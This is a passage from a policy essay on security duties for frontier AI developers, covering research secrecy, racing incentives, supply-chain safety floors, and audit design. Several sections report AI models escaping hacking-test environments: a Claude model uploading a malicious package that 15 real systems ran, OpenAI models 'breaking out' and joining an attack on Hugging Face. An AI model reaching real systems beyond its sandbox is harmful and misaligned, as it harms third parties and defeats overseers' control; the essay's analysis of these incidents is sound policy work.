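Researchers have measured the harms of secrecy and access controls more carefully in biology than in AI. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress tightened the rules on dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories had to register, and the government ran background checks on anyone who would handle the listed agents. Scientists warned that the rules would drive people out of the field.

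Dias and co-authors (2010) tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the 2002 law. After the law, more papers appeared each year, more researchers wrote them, and new researchers kept joining the field. More organisations worked together, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria.

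The study found two harmful changes. Authors left and joined the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on a comparison bacterium. Each paper also took roughly two to five times as much funding.

This is a better comparison for AI than most, because the rules restricted access to what researchers needed to study. But Congress also spent much more on defence against biological attacks in those years. New laboratories take time to build and to produce papers, and a sudden increase in funding probably pays for some weaker projects. Scientists may also have stopped publishing some sensitive results. The fivefold figure therefore reflects more than the effect of the security rules, and the growth in papers is weak evidence of what the rules would have done without the extra money.

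If strict security tripled the cost of a safety experiment on a frontier model, a team would need three times the budget to do the same work. Congress paid for much of the equivalent increase in biology research costs. An AI law that imposed the security duty without funding it would leave the developer to choose between spending more and doing less safety research.

### Export controls on hacking tools

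Security researchers faced a similar problem with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of weapons and sensitive technology. In December 2013 its members added controls on systems for creating and operating "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it. They wanted to stop companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. But someone who reports a flaw to a software company may have to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology.

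When the US proposed its version of the controls in 2015, the Commerce Department received nearly 300 comments, many from people worried about the effect on legitimate security research. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. The same year, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan because the controls were difficult to comply with. Researchers at the contest win prizes for finding flaws, which the organisers then report to manufacturers.

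This is weaker evidence than the biology study. Google was predicting the effects of a rule it opposed, and HP's withdrawal was a single event. There is no good count of the flaws that researchers left unreported because of the controls. Still, the governments involved took the problem seriously. The US dropped its first version, and in 2017 the members of the arrangement exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The revised US rule did not take effect until 2022.

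The exemption depended on how the researcher used the information, so it let people share an exploit to get a flaw fixed without making it legal to sell the same exploit to a spy agency. AI rules that restrict information about jailbreaks or ways to steal weights would need a similar exemption from the start.

### Does hiding a system make it safer?

Secrecy can also weaken security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to use cipher systems that would remain safe even if the enemy captured a description of them. Security specialists have generally agreed ever since, mostly from experience. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for part of this view.

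In the model, hackers look for flaws in an open system or a closed one. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and bad hackers exploit it. Examining the open system is free, while examining the closed one costs *k*. The first hacker to find a flaw gets a reward, and bad hackers get more, because a useful flaw may be worth far more to criminals than a company's bounty for reporting it. A more skilled hacker has a better chance of finding a flaw first, and each additional rival lowers that chance.

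Suppose *k*, the added cost of examining the closed system, is 2, and a flaw is worth 5 to a good hacker and 20 to a bad one. Fewer people look at the closed system, so a hacker of a given skill has an 80% chance of winning there and a 60% chance at the open one. Choosing the closed system adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the good hacker's expected reward, which is less than the added cost. It adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the bad hacker's expected reward, which is more than the added cost. The good hacker therefore examines the open system and the bad hacker examines the closed one.

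Closed systems are harder to examine, which deters the hackers with the least to gain, and those hackers are disproportionately the ones who would have reported a flaw. Park and Park prove that the first person to find a flaw is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed than if it is open.

A closed system may still be safer, because obscurity may stop anyone from finding a flaw at all. Suppose hackers find a flaw in 20% of closed systems and 90% of open ones, and the finder is malicious in 60% of the closed cases and 20% of the open ones. Malicious hackers then find flaws in 12% of closed systems and 18% of open ones, so secrecy helps. If there are enough hackers to find a flaw in nearly every system, those figures approach 60% and 20%, and secrecy does harm.

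Park and Park show that their result holds when the number of hackers is large enough and bad hackers are sufficiently more likely to expect very high rewards. They argue that the number needn't be huge. If a system attracts five hackers on average, the chance that it attracts none is below 1%.

The result applies better to a frontier developer's protections than to its weights. In the model, "open" means that a system is well documented and its owner welcomes researchers and doesn't sue them. The model also assumes that reported flaws get fixed. A developer can fix a login system or a safeguard on its own service, but it can't fix copies of weights that people have already downloaded. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the weights resemble the key, which should stay secret, and the safeguards resemble the cipher system, which shouldn't need to be secret.

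Other assumptions fit less well. Good and bad hackers are equally skilled in the model, but a state intelligence service may be much more skilled than volunteers looking for bounties. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than people can fix them. They expect this to strengthen their result, because good hackers gain less satisfaction from reports that nobody acts on. But it also weakens the assumption that a system is safe once a good hacker has found the flaw, since someone else can discover the same flaw before it is fixed. The paper is a proof about an idealised contest and has no data on real systems.

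### The dispute over AI and cryptography

In late 2026 the same argument arose over AI research into encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described its model's attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was choosing new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If public AI attacks on the new methods failed, people would have more reason to trust them.

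The later findings concerned encryption that people already rely on. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, and it is unclear whether all three did.

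The New York Times made the request public on 3 December. According to its account, summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Days later, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was considering limits. On 8 December the NSA disputed that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The reports rely on unnamed sources, so exactly what the NSA requested remains uncertain.

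In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new US standards. They did not announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

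Withholding the methods obviously protects the public, but the case for withholding the timelines is less clear. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and outsiders can't check that without dates. Rivals might learn from the dates how quickly a capable model can find such weaknesses, but outsiders could also see how long the companies waited to report them.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues that encryption becomes trusted by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

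Her argument is strong when research leads to an earlier warning. Suppose replacing vulnerable encryption takes three years, and a hostile state would discover the weakness on its own in two. A warning today leaves systems exposed for one year. If a pause in research delayed the warning by a year, they would be exposed for two. But if spies steal the finding today, they can use it for all three years. If the probability of immediate theft is *q*, the average exposure with research is 1 + 2*q* years, which is less than the two years under a pause only if *q* is below 50%.

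Goldwasser's argument is weaker once the warning has been issued. On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to the new encryption, and further work on breaking the old kind wouldn't make that warning come sooner. It might show which systems to replace first, but it would also give spies more to steal. The case for research on the replacements is stronger, because everyone is about to depend on them and a flaw would be much easier to fix now than later. A request to restrict work on the old encryption but keep testing the new standards would therefore be easier to defend than a general pause.

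The restrictions will probably affect outside researchers too. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A university cryptographer who tests a cipher by trying to break it makes much the same requests as an attacker. If the safeguards block both, the companies' own staff will keep a powerful research tool that independent experts lose.

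Developers may also become less candid with the government. The companies came forward with their findings and, if the accounts are right, the government asked them to stop. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it, and likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". A developer that expects to lose a line of research if it reports a finding has a reason to delay reporting. However, VandeHei also says all three companies were pleased when the NSA warned the public sooner than they had expected, which gives them a reason to report again.

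### Different rules for weights and findings

Much of the conflict comes from treating everything about a model as equally secret. Rules could instead protect each kind of information according to what an attacker would gain from it and who else needs it.

| Information | Who needs it | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a dangerous model | Very few people | Only if free copies would be acceptably safe |
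| Design of the safeguards | Outside security researchers | From the start, except for keys and passwords |
| Results of safety tests | Regulators, customers and other researchers | Promptly, without instructions for misuse |
| A flaw that others have to fix | Whoever can fix it | After the repair, or at a deadline |

**Secure access.** Outside researchers can study a model without taking a copy by sending their experiments to the developer's machines and getting the results back. Some experiments only require querying the model, but others require retraining it or recording its internal values inside the isolated network. Brundage concedes that badly designed interfaces have let outsiders steal parts of models, so each new kind of access needs testing.

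If outside researchers studied a model on the developer's machines, the developer would have to check their results before releasing them, which would give it an opportunity to block embarrassing ones. A law could allow the developer to object only on security grounds, give it ten working days to do so, and have an independent party settle disputes. Researchers would still depend on the developer's machines, so open-weight models remain useful even where such access exists.

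Delayed publication is already common in software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The delay protects users, and the deadline prevents companies from citing security to withhold the details indefinitely.

Ninety days would be far too short for a weakness in the internet's encryption, because millions of organisations have to replace their systems. Publication could happen in stages. The public would learn at once that a weakness exists, as it did on 2 December, and the operators of the most exposed systems would get more detail privately. The method would stay secret until most of those operators had moved. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their methods. Their own schedule would be a poor guide to when publication is safe, because they expect to finish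 moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals, banks and governments will probably take much longer.

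## Competitors and suppliers: how a duty on one company changes what others do

A security duty can also affect companies it doesn't cover. If thieves can no longer steal a developer's best model, its rivals have more reason to try to build one first, and some of them may not be able to afford the same protection. Suppliers may do less about security if another company in the supply chain has to meet a standard.

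### Do secure weights speed up the race?

Securing model weights makes it more valuable to build the best model first. If a rival can steal that model within weeks, the winner's lead is short. Preventing theft lets the winner keep more of the benefit and leaves the loser with less, so both have more reason to spend heavily on winning.

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize *V*, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. A company that spends *x* against a rival's *y* expects to earn *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. One more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)², and the company stops adding units when that gain falls to 1. If both spend the same amount, this happens when *V*/(4*x*) = 1, so each spends a quarter of the prize.

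Suppose two rivals are competing for a prize worth 100. If theft halves its value, each spends 12.5. If better security preserves 90 of the value, each spends 22.5. Their chances of winning are still even, but together they spend 45 instead of 25. If the extra money pays for faster development and testing doesn't increase, better security makes the race more dangerous.

Whether security benefits the rivals depends on who the thief is. If an outsider steals the model and that part of the prize is lost to both rivals, security raises what each expects after costs from 12.5 to 22.5. If the loser of the race is the thief, theft might leave the winner with 75 and the loser with 25, while security would leave them with 95 and 5. Spending depends on the gap between winning and losing, which again grows from 50 to 90, so it rises exactly as before. But the rivals share 100 either way, so security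 lowers what each expects after costs from 37.5 to 27.5. This second case fits two competing countries better than two American companies, which are unlikely to steal each other's weights.

One reply is that good security lets the leading developer slow down. A developer six months ahead could spend four months on testing and still finish first, as long as nobody can steal the model in the meantime. If a rival could steal it at any moment, the lead might amount to only a few weeks.

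There is some evidence that leaders do slow down. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. A Google DeepMind employee told Business Insider that only the leaders were in a position to do this, and doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. A secure lead makes it easier for a developer to slow down, but the developer still needs a reason. OpenAI paused because its models had broken out, and nothing suggests that it paused because its weights were safe from thieves.

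Theft can also intensify a race by keeping it close. Suppose that without theft the follower is so far behind that its dollars are only a fifth as effective as the leader's. Each company then spends 5/36 of the prize, which is 12.5 for a prize of 90. They would spend exactly the same amount if theft halved the prize but kept them level. Security therefore increases spending if the follower's dollars are more than a fifth as effective as the leader's, and reduces it if they are less effective than that.

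A thief may also be a more reckless developer than the company it stole from. Ladish (2024) argues in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that an organisation willing to steal a model is unlikely to follow the victim's careful plans for using it. Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, expects such a thief to be under pressure and to race ahead.

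Strong protection would also take money away from the race. Ladish guesses that security strong enough to stop the most capable states (RAND's SL5) would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. If both rivals in the example had to spend a third of their 22.5 on security, each would have 15 left for racing, slightly more than the 12.5 each would spend with theft.

If only one of them had to pay, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 40%, assuming the prize stayed at 90 for both. A careful company therefore has a strong reason to want the same rule for everyone. Similar worries about rivals helped persuade Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Senator Wiener's office makes a related argument for SB 53, that turning voluntary commitments into law would "establish a level playing field".

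The racing argument is untested because there is no data on whether developers or governments spend more when weights are more secure. The result in the example depends mostly on how much of the prize a developer would lose to theft, which is also unknown. The loss may be less than half, since open-weight models already catch up within months.

### Fixed costs and smaller developers

Much of the cost of security is fixed. An isolated network costs about as much to design for a small developer as for a large one. If a standard costs $60 million a year to meet, that is 0.3% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 30% for one that earns $200 million.

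Researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School found that a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%, according to a January 2026 opinion piece in Fortune. That fall of 20 percentage points implies that compliance already took 10% of the startup's revenue. At a company where it took 0.1%, the same increase would lower the margin by only 0.2 points. The piece is about state AI rules in general, such as those for employment software, so we can't infer from it what a security rule would cost.

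Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties. Brookings, a think tank, estimated that only about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, earned enough to fall under those duties. In an earlier letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't, and asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules.

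The exemption moves the burden to companies just above the threshold. A developer with $600 million in revenue would still spend 10% of it on meeting the $60 million standard. The publicly funded designs that Brundage proposed would help these companies more, because they reduce the fixed cost without lowering the standard.

Ladish sees a strong security argument for centralising AI development in fewer companies. Every additional company holding dangerous weights is another place to steal them from, and he expects some companies to have weak security even if all of them have to aim for SL5. However, he is also quite worried about a government monopoly over the technology.

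### OpenAI's request and the "moat"

OpenAI's request in August that California strengthen SB 53 revived the suspicion that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* made this accusation after Altman testified to the Senate in 2023. It argued that established companies often want regulation because smaller ones can't meet the costs.

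In its August request, OpenAI asked that developers be required to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security controls and reaching its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might not be able to afford such costs. The requirements might therefore help OpenAI keep its head start, as well as help prevent a catastrophe.

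Suppose monitoring costs every developer $50 million a year and OpenAI has already decided to pay for it. A law that requires monitoring would then add nothing to OpenAI's costs but would add $50 million a year to the costs of each competitor that doesn't already monitor. OpenAI would gain from the law even if its only motive were safety.

If the new duties applied to the same five to eight companies as SB 53's heavier duties, most of the cost would fall on companies such as Google and Meta, which can easily afford it. Startups would be exempt until they grew. The duties would put the most pressure on developers that are just large enough to be covered and have spent little on monitoring, which are probably also the companies a safety regulator would worry about.

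OpenAI answered the accusation two weeks later. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that frontier safety rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or small developers. He added that federal rules shouldn't entrench incumbents or act as disguised restrictions on open-weight models. He also endorsed California's two auditing bills just before the governor signed them, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills on its list.

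There is still a commercial motive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. According to The Next Web, Lehane has named open models, many of them Chinese, as the source of the coming attacks. But the August request does little against those competitors, because it covers what a developer does during training and testing and would not stop anyone from publishing weights afterwards.

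OpenAI's record fits more than one explanation. It fought California's 2024 bill and didn't support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it, which is odd for a company that wanted regulation to hold back competitors. It may have opposed rules while they would have been expensive for it and supported them once it had already paid for what they required. It may also have changed its mind after its own models attacked another company. Brundage, quoted by The Next Web, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

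A mixed motive is a good reason to read the proposed text carefully, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one. It matters more who would have to pay and whether the duty would stop incidents like the one in July. I think this request does reasonably well on both counts, provided the final law keeps the exemption for small companies.

### Have companies moved or delayed launches?

A company could also respond to a state's rules by leaving. People raised this possibility in the debate over SB 1047, and Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* records that Wiener dismissed it in August 2024. There is no documented case of a frontier developer leaving California because of that bill or SB 53. Moving a head office would help only if the law depended on where a company is based, and a developer that moved to New York or Illinois would face similar laws.

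Developers have delayed some work over security, but not because of California's law. OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 12 days at the federal government's request. It also decided on its own to pause some internal work on its model Astra until it had stronger controls.

A delay changes competition mainly when it affects one company and not its rivals. During the 19 days in June when Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models, its customers could buy from OpenAI or Google. If all three had faced the same restriction, none would have lost many customers to the others. Uneven enforcement can shift business between large developers even if the written rule treats them equally.

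### When a duty on the customer lets the supplier do less

Most AI products involve at least two companies. An upstream company builds a general-purpose model, and a downstream company adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. A regulator must decide which of them is responsible for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak requirement on the downstream company alone can make the product less safe.

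In the simplest version of their model, the upstream company first brings the product to a safety level *u*. The downstream company sees this and adds *d*, so the final level is *u* + *d*. The companies' costs are *u*² and *d*² respectively, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product.

Suppose revenue is 4 for each unit of safety and the companies always split it equally, so each receives 2 per unit. The downstream company earns 2(*u* + *d*) − *d*², which is highest at *d* = 1 whatever the upstream company has done. The upstream company expects this and chooses *u* to maximize its own earnings, 2(*u* + 1) − *u*², which are highest at *u* = 1. Without a rule, safety is therefore 2 and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

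Now a regulator requires the downstream company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.6. The product already exceeds that level, but the upstream company can now add nothing and leave the downstream company to reach 1.6 alone. The upstream company then has no costs and earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is better than 3. The downstream company earns 3.2 − 1.6² = 0.64, which is much less than before but still better than leaving the market, so it complies and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

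The table shows what happens under several minimum levels, or floors.

| Upstream floor | Downstream floor | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream earns | Downstream earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

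An upstream floor of 1 restores the old result, because the upstream company can no longer leave all the work to its customer. Without that floor, any downstream floor between 1.5 and 2 reduces safety. The upstream company earns twice the downstream floor if it adds nothing, and this exceeds 3 only when the floor is above 1.5. A downstream floor below 1.5 changes nothing, and one above 2 raises safety by definition. In the third row, though, the downstream company has no profit left, and the upstream company does just enough work to keep it in business.

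The last row is the most encouraging, since the product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. They couldn't reach this result through an informal promise, because once the upstream company had added 1.2, the downstream company would do better by adding only 1. A law makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation. This is another possible motive for OpenAI's request, although the model covers a supplier and its customer, not rivals.

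### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The upstream company has to move first and be sure the regulator will enforce the downstream floor. Customers have to pay for extra safety, and one company's work has to be able to replace the other's. The downstream company can add safety but can't remove any. Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

The example also keeps the revenue split fixed. In reality, a downstream company whose profit was about to fall from 3 to 0.64 would demand a larger share. Laufer and colleagues let the two companies bargain after the regulator announces the rule and still found cases where a weak floor reduced safety. In their example, safety was 0.5 without a rule and the floor was 0.49, so the loss was tiny.

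They also proved that at least one weak floor reduces safety whenever the companies share revenue in fixed proportions, unless one company gets all of it. The range of harmful floors narrows as the downstream company's share grows. If it received three-quarters of the revenue in the example above, only floors between 1.75 and 2 would reduce safety.

A more complicated version includes the product's performance as well as its safety and has three downstream companies in different fields. In one numerical example, a floor on those companies alone reduced safety in two of the three fields. Adding a floor on the upstream company prevented this. All of these results are theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect among AI companies.

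The model is about safety, and extending it to security works only in some cases. Suppose both companies hold a copy of the weights, and a thief targets whichever is less protected. Overall security is then the lower of the two companies' protection levels, so one company's work can't replace the other's. With the same revenue and costs, an upstream company protected to level *u* earns 2*u* − *u*² as long as the downstream company is at least as secure. Its earnings are highest at *u* = 1, with or without a downstream floor of 1.2. The floor no longer backfires, but it doesn't help either, because the downstream company pays for protection that the thief can avoid by going upstream.

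Customers also find security harder to observe than safety. If they can't tell a secure supplier from an insecure one, better security brings in no extra revenue, and in the model neither company has a commercial reason to provide any. Even a weak minimum requirement on one company would then produce more security than no requirement.

The backfiring result therefore applies best when two companies guard against the same danger, one after the other, and either could stop it alone. In a test of a model's hacking ability, for example, the company that runs the test environment can cut that environment off from the internet, and the developer can watch what the model does and stop it. If a law made only the developer responsible, the test company would have less reason to check its network.

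### Outside test providers

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems in 2026 during hacking tests run by the same provider, Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular attributed each incident to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

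In a post that Willison quotes, Anthropic blamed the open internet connection in its tests on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". In one case, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. OpenAI's model compromised a website that happened to have the same name as the target in Irregular's exercise.

Anthropic says it started searching its own records for problems on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all such tests the same day and discovered three incidents the next. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach at that point had not noticed anything. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led a competitor to look for problems, a useful effect that a disclosure law could encourage.

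In August, while preparing records to share with METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the same partner had built all four evaluations. The problem had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months, although both companies could have caught it.

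The case shows that a safeguard can fail when two companies share responsibility for it, even if each company specializes in security or employs many people who do. It doesn't confirm the backfiring model, because neither company seems to have calculated that it could save money by leaving the work to the other, and no law required either of them to isolate the tests in a particular way.

Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the same problem had affected other clients. SB 53's reporting duties apply to frontier developers, so a test provider that doesn't build frontier models has none. A client that hasn't searched its own records therefore depends on Irregular to warn it.

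### Cloud hosts

Many companies pay an outside host, called an inference provider, to run AI models for them. On 6 October 2026, one of these hosts, Fireworks AI, discovered that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the breach reached three of Fireworks AI's customers.

The attacker used the host's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts never went off. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained more passwords, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. At Notion, the exposed data included transcripts of customers' AI chats.

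Each customer could have reduced the damage in advance by giving Fireworks less data or limiting where its keys worked, and Fireworks could have protected its credentials better. As in the testing example, a rule that covered only one side might therefore lead the other to relax. But once Fireworks holds a copy of Uber's data, Uber can't protect that copy by securing its own network. This is closer to the case in which thieves choose the weaker company.

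A host may also keep data that its customers believe it deletes. The service OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many hosts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested such hosts with about two million prompts over several months. Each prompt contained fake login details, so when someone tried to use them, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read. At least three hosts showed signs of leaks.

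OpenRouter dropped three hosts in November. It also stopped listing 125 connections to particular models as keeping no data, and won't list them that way again until they pass a test. Losing a large customer is a real penalty, and no regulator imposed it. But OpenRouter had not named the hosts by 1 December, so their other customers couldn't use the information, and the hosts may lose only OpenRouter's business.

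A customer's mistake can let attackers use a cloud platform even when the platform itself is secure. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents ran code on the cloud platform Modal. Fortune (2026) quotes Modal as saying that a customer had published an access point without a password, which let anyone on the internet run code, and that its own platform was not compromised. A duty on Modal to keep its systems secure would not have prevented this, but a duty to require passwords by default might have. It would probably be easier for one platform to do this than for every customer to remember.

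### Software vendors

AI companies also depend on software that other people write. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces an October attack to a mistake in May at the LiteLLM project, which makes a widely used tool for AI developers. The project accidentally published a file containing a master key. Its staff noticed and removed the file but didn't cancel the key.

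An attacker later used the key to take control of the project's code and release a version that stole passwords. It was available for about two hours, but the security company Wiz counted roughly 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon logins.

LiteLLM could have prevented this by cancelling a key, which takes minutes. The harm fell mostly on its users, an externality like the ones that lead developers to underinvest in security. A security duty on a developer doesn't correct this unless the developer can influence its vendors, and a developer using a free open-source project has no contract it can threaten to end.

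Attackers can also exploit smaller tools. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, attackers got into the hosting company Vercel by compromising an AI tool that one employee used. They took over the employee's work account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems. A law that covered only Vercel's own servers would not have applied to the tool where the attack began.

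### Duties for the whole chain

A developer with a strict duty can pass part of it on to suppliers through contracts. It can also drop a supplier that fails, as OpenAI did with the analytics company Mixpanel after a breach in 2025. But it can do so only after someone discovers the failure, and it may have little choice but to keep a failing supplier if few others can do the job.

Protecting only the main company can leave an attacker many other targets. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs were worth more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others. For model weights, a rule that addresses this problem would require every company holding a copy to meet the same security level, whether or not it trained the model.

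When two companies guard against the same danger, a rule can require a minimum task from each. For example, it could require a test provider to isolate its network and the developer to confirm the isolation before every test, perhaps by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. This corresponds to the upstream floor in the model. Some work would be duplicated, but that is a small burden compared with an attack on a real company.

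A duty to notify would help with intrusions that still happen. Lehane proposes that developers promptly inform any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. This duty would apply no matter whose environment had failed, and would have helped the organisations that hadn't noticed Claude's intrusions. A matching duty on test providers and hosts to warn all their clients would address Irregular's silence.

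Developers can also reduce the harm a breach at a supplier would cause. David recommends sending suppliers as little data as possible, restricting every key and practising cutting suppliers off quickly. These steps help even if the supplier's security never improves, and a small company can afford most of them.

Demanding the same high standard from every supplier could bring back the problem of fixed costs. Suppose ten developers each use a different test provider, and each provider has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a year. Faults then affect an average of 0.5 developers a year. If a stricter standard leaves only one provider in business, with a 2% chance of a fault, the average falls to 0.2, but any fault affects all ten developers. A fault at Irregular affected three of the leading developers in 2026, so a regulator that raises the standard for test providers should also check how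 many are left.

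## Audits and security tests that are hard to game

Most remedies for these effects depend on someone checking that a power plant divided its controls, a developer ran its tests, or a test provider isolated its network. But checkers respond to incentives too. An auditor may want to keep a client, and an inspector with a long queue may approve anything that looks complete.

Suppose a developer hires its own auditor, which earns $1 million a year in profit from the work and hopes to keep it for five more years. If a critical report has a 40% chance of losing the auditor this client, honesty costs it $2 million on average. A false clean report might have a 10% chance of being exposed and costing the auditor $10 million in other business, or $1 million on average, so lying is cheaper. A regulator could change this by choosing and paying the auditor itself, since a critical report would then cost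 the auditor nothing. It could also recheck enough audits to raise the chance of exposure above 20%, which would make lying more expensive than honesty.

### The experiment in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried both remedies at once. The state requires certain heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly emissions audit, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. An auditor could already serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

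In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues put about half of 473 factories under a new audit system for two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

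Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers', so the cluster came from the auditors' reports rather than the factories' actual emissions.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

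Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but the share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain, because a few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

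The experiment can't show which part of the system mattered most, because every factory in the new system got every part. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. The system still had a weakness, because factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day.

### Copying the experiment with few developers and few auditors

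Gujarat's regulator approved the changes and joined the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. The regulator already had the power to demand audits. California's SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, so the state would need a new law to require them.

Paying auditors centrally would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge each large developer a fee and pay auditors a fixed rate high enough to cover a thorough audit.

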